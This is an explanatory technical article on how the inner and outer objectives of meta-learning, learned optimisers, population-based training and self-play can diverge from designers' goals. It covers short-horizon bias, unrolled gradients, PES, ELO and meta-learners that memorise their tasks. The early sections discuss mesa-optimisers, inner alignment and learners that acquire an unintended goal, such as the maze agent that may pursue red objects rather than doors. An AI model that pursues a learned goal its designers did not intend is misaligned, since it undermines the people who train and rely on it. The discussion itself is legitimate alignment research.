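# Inner objectives that diverge from the designer's goal in meta-learning and multi-agent training

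## Two levels of training and the objectives at each

In machine learning, a programmer chooses a measure of success, called the objective, and a procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) step by step to improve that measure. When lower is better, the measure is called a loss. The most common procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction each weight has to move to reduce the loss, then moves each weight slightly in that direction.

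Some training has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a learner improves or acts by pursuing one objective. In the outer loop, a slower process compares learners, or the settings that produced them, by another objective and then selects or adjusts them. Meta-learning, which trains a learning procedure according to how well its learners perform, has this structure by definition. Training a population of agents, or agents against one another, often has it too. The outer loop can find learning procedures that no engineer would write by hand, but a learner can also do well by its own objective while the designers get something they did not want.

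### The goal and the two objectives

Suppose the owner of a driving school wants graduates who drive safely for the next forty years. She can't wait that long to compare lesson plans, so she keeps the one with the highest pass rate on the official test. From lesson to lesson, the pupils try to make fewer of the mistakes that the instructor marks. Safe driving is the designer's goal, meaning what the people who set up the training want from the finished system, whether or not any formula captures it. The pass rate is the outer objective, and the number of marked mistakes is the inner objective.

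The inner objective can diverge from the outer objective, or the outer objective from the designer's goal. For example, a driving instructor who never marks pupils down for missing a mirror check will produce pupils who have clean lesson records but fail the test. A lesson plan that drills the test routes may raise the pass rate without making anyone a safer driver.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names two related problems. "Outer alignment" is the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intended goal. "Inner alignment" is the problem of matching a trained network's own objective to the training objective, and it applies only when the network has itself become an optimiser (a mesa-optimiser) with an objective that nobody wrote down. In ordinary meta-learning, the engineers usually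 write the inner objective themselves, but it can still conflict with the outer one.

### The two-level problem as a formula

Mathematicians call such a problem bilevel. Write $\theta$ for the outer parameters (the lesson plan), $w$ for the inner parameters (a pupil's habits), and $L_{in}$ and $L_{out}$ for the two losses. The inner loop takes $K$ steps of size $\alpha$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \nabla_w L_{in}(w_k, \theta)$$

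The outer loop then looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{out}\big(w_K^{(i)}(\theta)\big)$$

The outer objective is to find the outer parameters whose learners have the lowest average outer loss after $K$ steps on each of $N$ tasks. In the school example, each pupil is a task, $K$ is the number of lessons, and the outer loss is the failure rate on the test.

*Far-HO* (2018), which describes a software package for bilevel problems, uses the usual pair of losses, in which the inner objective is the error on training examples and the outer objective is the error on validation examples that the inner loop does not use. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) extends this pairing to meta-learning by summing each error over many tasks, each with its own training and validation sets. The textbook version of the problem runs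 the inner loop to its minimum, but real training stops it after $K$ steps, and the size of $K$ matters a good deal.

The inner and outer losses need not resemble each other. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) points out that the inner loss must be computable from what the system will observe in use, while the outer loss may draw on supervision that exists only during training. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) used labels only in the outer loop. In the inner loop, a network learned from unlabelled data by an update rule that was itself a set of small neural networks. The outer loop fitted a linear model to the network's features on a few labelled examples, measured how well that model classified a second batch, and adjusted the update rule to improve the result. They criticized older objectives, such as accurate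 reconstruction of the input, for yielding useful features only as a side effect.

They also compared earlier methods by what happens at each level. Five of them show how much the arrangement can vary.

| Method | Inner loop | What the outer loop adjusts | Outer objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimisation | Many steps of ordinary training | Settings such as the step size | Training or validation loss |
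| Architecture search | Supervised training of a network | The network's layout | Validation loss |
| Learned optimisers | Many steps on a fixed loss | The function that computes weight updates | Average or final loss |
| MAML | One gradient step on the training loss | The weights from which learning starts | Training loss or reward |
| Evolved Policy Gradient | Gradient descent on a learned loss | The loss function itself | Reward |

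Evolved Policy Gradients is the exception, because the outer loop, not the engineers, produces the objective that the learner pursues.

An outer objective can affect a learner's behaviour even where several outcomes have the same inner loss. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) trained a learned optimiser, a function that sets another model's weight updates in place of a hand-written rule, to lower the loss on validation data. They then ran it on the surface $f(x, y) = \frac{1}{2}(x - y)^2$, where every point with $x = y$ is equally good. Adam, a standard hand-written optimiser, went to the nearest such point. The learned optimiser also moved towards the diagonal, but it drifted towards (0, 0) as well, as if the loss included a penalty on large weights, which it did not. Such penalties often help a model on new data, which is probably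 why the outer loop produced this behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent that observes the state of an environment, chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and receives a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's objective as the expected sum of rewards. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the discounted sum is called the return. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic.

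Policy gradient methods raise the expected return directly. The policy, usually a neural network with weights $w$, gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi_w(a \mid s)$. The agent plays one episode, adds up the discounted return $G_k$ that followed each step $k$, and changes its weights, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1} G_k \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_k \mid s_k)$$

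The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable. A positive return moves the weights in that direction, and a negative return moves them in the opposite direction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that, over many episodes, actions with high return become more likely and actions with low return become less likely. This simplest version is called REINFORCE. Its estimates are noisy, so engineers commonly subtract a baseline from $G_k$, such as the expected return from that state. The update does not depend on why an action led to a high return, and it leaves out anything the designer cares about that the reward omits.

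### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) wraps an outer loop around many learners at once. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) note in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* that the metric $Q$ "we truly care to optimise" often differs from the objective $\hat{Q}$ that gradient descent can use. In machine translation, for instance, researchers want a high BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, but usually cannot optimise it directly. Each member of the population has its own weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It takes gradient steps on $\hat{Q}$, and the system periodically evaluates it on $Q$. In one common version, a member in the bottom 20% of the ranking then copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random member of the top 20%, and the system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 before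 training continues.

A toy problem from the same paper illustrates the mechanism. The true metric is $Q = 1.2 - (x^2 + y^2)$, which is highest at $x = y = 0$. The two workers cannot follow its gradient and can only climb a surrogate, $\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_1 x^2 + h_2 y^2)$, in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hyperparameters. Both start at (0.9, 0.9). One has $h = (1, 0)$ and shrinks only $x$, while the other has $h = (0, 1)$ and shrinks only $y$. Without copying, each gets stuck at a $Q$ of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the better one every four steps and then slightly changes direction, the pair reaches the maximum. Most of the gain comes from the copying, and the change of direction adds little.

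This kind of selection optimizes the evaluation score itself. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of image generators, they selected members by one version of a quality score and reported another, to avoid overfitting the population to the reported score.

### Self-play and games

Self-play is training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that an agent normally learns by querying its environment, which in a two-player game is the opponent. If the opponent is replaced with the same agent, the system generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, learned this way. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme in terms of a population of policies. A policy is trained against opponents sampled from the population and then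 added to it, after which all the policies are evaluated and the sampling is revised. Outside two-player games, the meaning of the term is less clear. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review, found many authors who claim self-play for their systems without any obvious contest between versions of a policy.

How useful self-play is depends on the game. Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff, given the strategies of all players. In a zero-sum game, $\sum_i u_i = 0$ whatever the players do, so in a two-player game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. All other games are general-sum, and in these the players may share some interests and may all lose together.

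A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. With $\pi_i^*$ for player $i$'s strategy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for the strategies of the rest, the condition is

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i$$

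so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random, a third of the time. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for everybody, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each do the best thing for themselves end up worse off than two who cooperate.

### Four weak points of an outer objective

The symbols in the two-level formula help locate what can go wrong. The number of steps $K$ may be too small, so the outer loop measures too early. The number of tasks $N$ may also be too small. $L_{out}$ may be replaced by a signal that the learners themselves produce. When several agents learn at once, each may have its own score, with no guarantee that the scores add up to what the designer wants.

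Engineers measure early mostly to save compute. If the driving school held its test in week three, a plan that started with parking drills would beat one that started with motorway driving, regardless of which produced better drivers by week thirty. For learned optimisers, Metz and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that running every inner task to completion takes too much compute, so engineers cut the unroll (one run of the inner loop) short. The outer loss over short unrolls differs from the outer loss over full ones and may have a different minimum, a problem known as truncation bias. PBT has a related problem because its selection is greedy, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this can lead to low performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, and PBT can perform worse than they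 do, presumably because lowering the rate improves results sooner.

With too few tasks, the average in the formula is a poor guide to performance on later tasks, because a small sample may not represent them. In 2020, Metz and colleagues tested this by training optimisers on sets of different sizes, drawn from around 6,000 tasks, and scoring each optimiser on the same unseen tasks. Small sets gave poor results, and larger ones gave lower losses and more consistent performance.

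A missing outer objective is harder to notice, because the training still produces scores. The rules of Go settle who won a game, but beating a copy of itself does not show how well a learner would play against unfamiliar opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version could win every round of training while cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Ground truth, a check of success that does not depend on the learner or its opponents, would expose the cycle. Some set-ups also lack fixed rules like Go's for deciding success, and a learner judges each attempt instead.

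Training each agent on its own score causes problems mainly in general-sum games. For example, a city that wants traffic to flow might reward each driver for arriving early. Every driver may learn the task well and the junction may still jam. A naive learner improves its own return and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, although they are learning too. Even if all the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its strategy alone, their total payoff may be low.

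### Objectives in the code and objectives inferred from behaviour

Some inner objectives are written in code, such as the loss that a learned optimiser has to lower or the reward formula of a game. Others are only an observer's conclusion that a system acts as if it pursued something. Hubinger and colleagues call this second kind a behavioural objective and distinguish it from an objective that the system uses in its own search. A bottle cap, in their example, reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search for ways to do so, because a human designer did the searching. The code establishes what training rewarded, but not necessarily what the system pursues afterwards, when it acts on whatever it has learned and the reward no longer steers it.

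It may be impossible to tell from the training record which objective an agent has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" predict the same behaviour in all of those mazes. Telling them apart requires a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Knowing a system's objective would not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new setting either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known outcome, and that has correctly learned the effect of each treatment on its patients. It then encounters patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of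 the world that are both consistent with everything the system has done and observed so far. Their numbers imply that, for the new patients, treatment 1 succeeds in 4 out of 5 cases and treatment 0 in 1 out of 5 under one model, while under the other treatment 1 succeeds in 2 out of 5 and treatment 0 in 4 out of 5. Even an observer with perfect records therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. If the new condition was already common in the training data, the observer can sometimes rule a decision out. When a system behaves badly in a new setting, the cause may therefore be a wrong objective or a wrong belief about the world.

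Examining a system's internal states helps, but it has its own difficulties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that probing a network's internal states presupposes that goals can be listed and located there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence, and judges an agent's actions against what the agent internally represents as true as well as against the facts. An inferred objective therefore needs more support than a written one, including at least a test in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour, as the blue door does for the maze.

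## Learned optimisers judged after too few steps

Engineers shorten unrolls because it saves a lot of compute. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, point out that gradient-based tuning can need thousands of outer updates, each with its own inner run, so the search can take thousands of times as much compute as the training itself. With 5,000 outer updates and inner runs of 20,000 steps, the total is 100 million inner steps. Stopping each run after 100 steps cuts the total to 500,000.

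Wu and colleagues found that settings chosen after a short run often don't suit a long one. A short horizon (the number of inner steps before the measurement) favours step sizes that are too small, because small steps lower the loss at once, while the benefit of large ones comes later. They call this short-horizon bias. In the extreme case, the horizon is a single step and the schedule of step sizes is greedy. The inner objective is the right one throughout, but the outer objective diverges from the designer's goal because it rewards a low loss early in training rather than at the end.

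### The noisy quadratic model

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of data, so each gradient is a noisy estimate. Wu and colleagues model this with a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point appears to move from batch to batch:

$$\hat{L}(w) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i (w_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight in direction $i$, and $h_i$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises in that direction. The apparent minimum $c_i$ is a fresh random number at each step, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the true minimum lies at zero. Write $A_i$ for the expected value of $w_i^2$, the squared distance from the true minimum. The expected loss is then

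$$L = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i (A_i + \sigma_i^2)$$

No choice of weights can remove the $\sigma_i^2$ part. Training can only reduce the rest, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i A_i$, which is the excess loss.

A gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes $w_i$ to $(1 - \alpha h_i) w_i + \alpha h_i c_i$. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives the recursion

$$A_i^{new} = (1 - \alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

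The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is new error from the noise. A larger step size reduces the first, up to a point, and always increases the second. The greedy step size minimises the excess loss after one step. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha_{greedy} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}$$

The curvatures enter squared above the line and cubed below it, so the steep directions largely determine the result.

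### When greed is optimal

With only one direction, the greedy step size is $A / (h(A + \sigma^2))$, and the distance after the step is

$$A^{new} = \frac{A \sigma^2}{A + \sigma^2}$$

This is the lowest value any step size can reach, and it increases with the previous value of $A$. A worse result at one step therefore never helps later, so the greedy schedule is the best one for every horizon. The same holds in many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise, because they then behave alike.

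On a noiseless quadratic, a greedy schedule is also optimal if it tunes momentum (the fraction of the previous step added to the current one) as well as the learning rate. Choosing both greedily reproduces the conjugate gradient method, which at every iteration achieves the lowest loss that any gradient-based method can reach.

The problem arises when there is noise and curvature differs between directions, as in most neural network training, because one step size has to suit every direction. In a steep direction, the weights soon get close to the minimum, where noise makes them oscillate, and a smaller step reduces the oscillation immediately. In a flat direction, they are still far from the minimum, and only large steps move them noticeably. The greedy rule shrinks the step for the quick gain in the steep direction, which sacrifices the slower gain in the flat one.

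### A worked example with two directions

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from Wu and colleagues. Let the curvatures be 1 and 0.01, both noise variances 1, and the initial values of $A$ 1 and 100. Each direction then contributes 0.5 to an excess loss of 1.0. The first greedy step size is

$$\alpha = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.0001 \cdot 100}{1 \cdot 2 + 0.000001 \cdot 101} = \frac{1.01}{2.0001} \approx 0.505$$

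After this step, the two values of $A$ are about 0.50 and 98.99, and the formula gives a second step size of about 0.34. By step 500, the step size has fallen to about 0.016. By comparison, another schedule holds the step size at 0.5 for 400 steps, then follows the greedy rule, which lowers it over the last 100.

| Step | Excess loss, greedy | Excess loss, held at 0.5 and then lowered |
|---|---|---|
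| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

An outer loop that stopped both runs at step 20 would pick the greedy schedule, even though that schedule ends with about thirty times the excess loss of the other. Nearly all of that loss is in the flat direction, where $A$ falls only from 100 to about 78. The other schedule holds the step size at 0.5, and noise then keeps $A$ in the steep direction at about 1/3, so this schedule looks mediocre until the final decay removes most of that error.

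### Experiments with neural networks

Wu and colleagues first computed the effect for a quadratic with 1,000 directions of very unequal curvature, tuning step size and momentum together. After 250 steps the greedy schedule had reached a loss of 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best constant settings. A schedule optimised for step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the step size high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell. When they removed the noise, the greedy and optimised schedules coincided, as the theory predicts.

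They then turned to a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The outer loop trained it repeatedly from the same starting point and tuned two numbers, the initial step size $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$, in the schedule

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

The horizons were 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best decay exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best one for 20,000, so the schedule decayed far faster. In full runs of 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen at 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen at 20,000. The gap in classification errors was less drastic, but the 100-step schedule still left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test errors than the schedules chosen at longer horizons.

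A second experiment adjusted the step size and momentum during training, with a lookahead of only five steps. It used the digit network and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The step size quickly became very small from widely different starting values, and learning was much slower than with a constant, hand-tuned step size. Wu and colleagues also tried using a single batch for all five lookahead steps, which removes the noise from the forecast. The step sizes then grew so large that training became unstable.

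The researchers gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so that they could attribute a bad result to the objective rather than to a poor search. In some early trials, a weaker search had got stuck at settings that happened to work well, so improving the outer optimiser can make the finished network worse.

The bias does more harm on some problems than on others. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021), full horizons gave substantially better final results than short ones on the simpler UCI and Kin8nm datasets, but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The paper's tentative explanation is that on harder problems the search gets stuck in similar local optima whatever the horizon. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*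 (2020), lists of settings selected from short runs worked remarkably well in full runs of 10,000 steps. A user tries the settings on such a list one after another, which may be why a ranking error in the short runs does little harm.

A short horizon is correct for a learner that will only ever take a few steps. A later section describes an outer loop that optimised over a longer horizon than its designers intended.

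### Gradients through long unrolls

The obvious remedy is a longer unroll, but then the outer gradient itself becomes unreliable. To find out how the final loss depends on the step size, the usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through every inner step. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, write out the result for plain gradient descent:

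$$\frac{dL(w_T)}{d\alpha} = -\Big\langle g_T, \; \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H_j) \Big) g_i \Big\rangle$$

Here $T$ is the number of inner steps, $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$, $H_j$ is the curvature matrix at step $j$, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The long product matters most. In a single direction with constant curvature $h$, each of its factors is $1 - \alpha h$. If $\alpha h$ is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, its hundredth power is about 14,000, and its thousandth power has 42 digits. If $\alpha h$ is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, its hundredth power is about 0.00003, and the early steps have almost no influence.

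Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, studied an outer loop that tunes one step size on a noiseless quadratic. They proved that even in this simple case, the outer gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if the step size is below a critical value, and grows exponentially if it is above. Taking the logarithm of the final loss keeps the gradient bounded in theory, but backpropagation still fails in practice because it computes that gradient as a ratio of two exponentially large or small numbers.

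In real networks the outer loss also becomes jagged. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping every source of randomness fixed. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks. The slope at one point on such a surface is little help in choosing which direction to move.

Engineers commonly avoid such gradients by dividing the inner run into short windows and updating the outer parameters after each one. Although the inner run may still continue to the end, each window's gradient omits the effect of a change in those parameters on every loss after the window closes, so the short-horizon bias returns. Metz and colleagues demonstrated this by tuning Adam's learning rate for a small MNIST network over 10,000 inner steps, starting at 0.001, close to the best value. Short windows lowered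 the rate and worsened the outer loss, while windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate and improved the loss. Summed over the run, the short-window gradients were negatively correlated with the true gradient.

### Smoothing the outer loss

Metz and colleagues dealt with the jaggedness by optimising a blurred version of the outer loss, its average over small random changes to the outer parameters:

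$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\theta} \sim N(\theta, s^2 I)} \big[ L_{out}(\tilde{\theta}) \big]$$

with $s^2 = 0.01$. There are two ways to estimate the gradient of this average. One backpropagates through the unroll at several randomly changed copies of $\theta$ and averages the results. The other, evolution strategies, only measures the loss of each copy and moves $\theta$ towards the changes that lowered it. Backpropagation was far more precise at first, but late in training its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher than that of the alternative. They therefore weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

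$$g = \frac{g_{bp} / v_{bp} + g_{es} / v_{es}}{1 / v_{bp} + 1 / v_{es}}$$

where $v$ stands for the measured variance. When one estimate explodes, its weight falls to almost nothing. This made longer windows usable, and over 5,000 outer updates they lengthened them from 50 inner steps to 10,000.

The learned optimiser was a network of about 1,000 parameters, trained to optimise small convolutional networks on ten-class image problems. On new classes, it reduced the training loss faster in wall-clock time than tuned versions of Adam and two other standard methods. A second version, trained with validation loss as the outer objective, reached a lower test loss. The learned optimisers also beat Adam on most of 100 test problems, even after Adam was tuned by searching more than 2,000 combinations of its settings, including learning-rate decay. Outer training converged poorly with fixed windows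 of 10 or 100 steps, and results varied widely when the window was 1,000 steps from the start. Both the merged gradient and the gradual lengthening of the window were critical to performance.

Long windows take a lot of compute, however, and any window shorter than the full run still gives a biased gradient. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, introduced a method that keeps windows short without that bias. Ordinary evolution strategies make a new random change to the outer parameters in each window and attribute the window's loss to that change alone. The persistent version (PES) continues each copy of the inner run from one window to the next and attributes the loss to the sum of all the changes so far, so a loss late in the run also counts for or against earlier changes.

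Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST schedule experiment of Wu and colleagues with 5,000 inner steps and windows of 10 and 100 steps. Ordinary evolution strategies converged to poor schedules, while PES found the right one. They proved that the PES gradient estimate is unbiased for the blurred loss, and for the original loss if it is quadratic. The proof assumes that the outer parameters stay fixed during an inner run. In practice they change after every window, so later windows start from weights produced by an older version of the optimiser.

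Other researchers have kept exact gradients and changed the problem. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) shares hyperparameters across steps and uses forward-mode differentiation, so that memory does not grow with the horizon. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that standard training set-ups are not smooth enough for such gradients to be useful, and searches for smoother set-ups by changing, for example, the batch size or network width.

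### Longer horizons in 2026

An unbiased gradient does not help much with stages of training that the outer loop rarely reaches. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) observe that outer training normally starts every inner run from random weights. A common recipe samples run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps and favours short runs, so half end before about step 450. The outer loop therefore keeps training the optimiser on the early steps of a run long after it performs well on them.

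The ELO method also uses base unrolls of 100 to 2,000 steps, with PES windows of 50, but its unrolls can start from a saved state. After each unroll, the system stores the complete state at the step with the lowest loss, after which the run levelled off or diverged. The next unroll resumes from that state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Resumed unrolls follow on from one another, so the optimiser is trained on much later steps than any single unroll contains. The latest step reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9.

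On its own, frequent resuming destabilised outer training, because an untrained optimiser made errors that built up over the long runs. Huang and colleagues therefore first trained the learned optimiser to imitate an established one, the expert. At first the expert makes all the weight updates, and the outer loss measures how far the learned update differs from the expert's in direction and size. The learned optimiser then gradually takes over the updates, and the ordinary task loss gradually replaces the imitation loss. Early in training, the outer objective therefore compares two updates at the same step and does not depend on how soon the task loss falls.

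Huang and colleagues applied ELO to small_fc, a simple learned optimiser, and to Celo2, a recent and stronger one. Outer training used four tiny image problems and took less than seven hours on one H100 GPU. They then compared the optimisers with AdamW, a hand-designed variant of Adam, in runs of 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) |
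|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| small_fc | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

The language-model tests added Muon, a newer hand-written optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model it did better than AdamW and ordinary Celo2 but worse than Muon. All three runs took between 18,000 and 20,000 steps, so the weaker result on the largest model probably has more to do with model size than with the number of steps.

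Longer horizons account for only some of the improvement. When Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on small_fc, imitation alone brought a substantial gain. Adding the stored states increased the gain, and their advantage grew towards the end of training, as expected if they correct a short-horizon error.

### How much of the bias remains

ELO lets the outer loop cover the late stages of training, at least for runs of the length tested. Its gradient is unbiased only under conditions that real training does not fully meet. The proof assumes a quadratic loss, as the PES result does, and requires the system to save the whole PES state. ELO also chooses restart points with low loss, so outer training sees a different mix of states from an ordinary run. The outer objective sums the losses at all steps, so it still partly rewards a fast drop in loss, whatever the final loss.

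The choice of resume probability shows that a low-compute test can still mislead. A value of 0.1 gave the best result on a 10,000-step image task, but higher values did better on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, so Huang and colleagues settled on 0.8. Because they based that choice on results at the 124-million-parameter size, the win over Muon at that size is a less independent test than it appears.

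The largest reservation concerns the step size, which Wu and colleagues found that short horizons distort. In ELO's main tests, people chose a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually along a fixed curve, and searched for the best peak value separately for each optimiser. Celo2 leaves both the schedule and the peak value to the user by design. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Celo2* that its predecessor also learned the schedule and failed to generalise to large tasks. The recent successes are therefore mostly evidence about the learned direction of each update. They don't show whether an optimiser whose outer training uses so little compute could also learn when to take large or small steps.

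## Learners fitted to a few problems, or to one

A learned optimiser can also fail because its outer loop used too few problems. It can score well on them by relying on features that only those problems share, and longer unrolls do not correct this. Such a close fit is a fault if people will use the optimiser on other problems, but it may be what someone with a single hard problem wants, as long as the score measures success.

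### Failure after a change of activation function

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) reported an early example of this problem in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their optimiser was a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and it updated each weight separately. They trained it on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units. It still worked when they doubled the number of units or added a second layer, but it failed when they changed the activation function, which each unit applies to its input.

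The original function, the sigmoid, flattens out for large inputs, which makes its gradients there very small. The replacement, ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged. The optimiser had learned steps that suited the sigmoid's gradients. Its inner objective, lowering the loss, was the same for both networks, but its method only worked on networks like the one it was trained on.

### When the outer loss needs held-out data

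An optimiser can also overfit within a single task. It may lower the loss on the training examples by fitting their noise, which makes predictions on new examples worse. Wang and colleagues worked out when this matters for an outer loop that tunes one step size. Each of their tasks is a linear regression in $d$ dimensions, with

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + \xi$$

where $w^*$ is a hidden vector of length 1 and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The inner loop starts from zero and takes gradient steps on $n$ training examples. The outer loop can then measure the loss on the same $n$ examples ("train-by-train") or on fresh examples from the same task ("train-by-validation").

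Train-by-train provably does much worse when the examples are few, for instance $n = d/2$, and the noise is large. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, its error is close to $d\sigma^2/n$, the best possible.

Standard regression formulas show why. Suppose $d$ is large and $\sigma^2$ is 4. With $n = d/2$, the weights can fit every training example exactly, including the noise, and training leaves them at a squared distance of about 4.5 from $w^*$. Weights left at zero are at a squared distance of 1, but train-by-train still ranks the trained weights higher because their training loss is zero. With $n = 100d$, most of the noise averages out and full training reduces the squared distance to about 0.04, so the trained weights rank higher on both measures.

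Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with a neural network as the optimiser. However, they mention a proof by Bai and colleagues (2020) that train-by-train can work better than using held-out data when the data is noiseless, in a different problem where the outer loop chooses a common starting point for many tasks.

### Meta-learners that memorise their tasks

Testing a meta-learner on fresh examples from its training tasks does not show whether it can handle a new task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) describes learners that pass such tests but fail on new tasks. These learners receive a few labelled examples of a task and have to adapt to it before they answer further questions. If a single function can answer the questions in all the training tasks without those examples, the outer loop does not favour learners that use them.

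In one meta-learning problem, a network must estimate an object's orientation from a picture. Each object is a separate task with its own reference position, which the labelled examples reveal. A network trained on a few dozen objects can learn to recognise each one and memorise its reference position. It can then answer correctly on new pictures of those objects without using the labelled examples. Given a new object, it needs the examples, but it has learned to ignore them. The outer loss is low, but the designer's goal of a learner that adapts is not met.

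Standard tests of few-example classification avoid this by accident. They shuffle the labels for every task, so the same picture may belong to class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next. No fixed function can be right in both, so the learner has to use the examples. Where shuffling makes no sense, as with orientation, Yin and colleagues penalize the amount of information the outer loop stores in the weights. Remembering many tasks then incurs a larger penalty than using the examples.

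Recent learned optimisers have less room for this kind of memory. Their core is often a network of about 200 parameters that applies the same rule to every weight, so it could hardly store a solution for each training problem. It can still overfit to the typical gradient size or run length in training.

### VeLO: more tasks and more compute

Metz, Harrison and colleagues tried to solve the problem by scale with VeLO, released in 2022. Its outer loop covered a large and varied collection of tasks, with runs of up to 200,000 steps. This took 4,000 TPU months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), which Moudgil and colleagues estimate in *Celo2* to be about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. A recurrent network tracks each weight matrix and sets up a much smaller network, which computes the updates for the individual weights. The user specifies only the length of the run, and VeLO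 sets the step size and its schedule.

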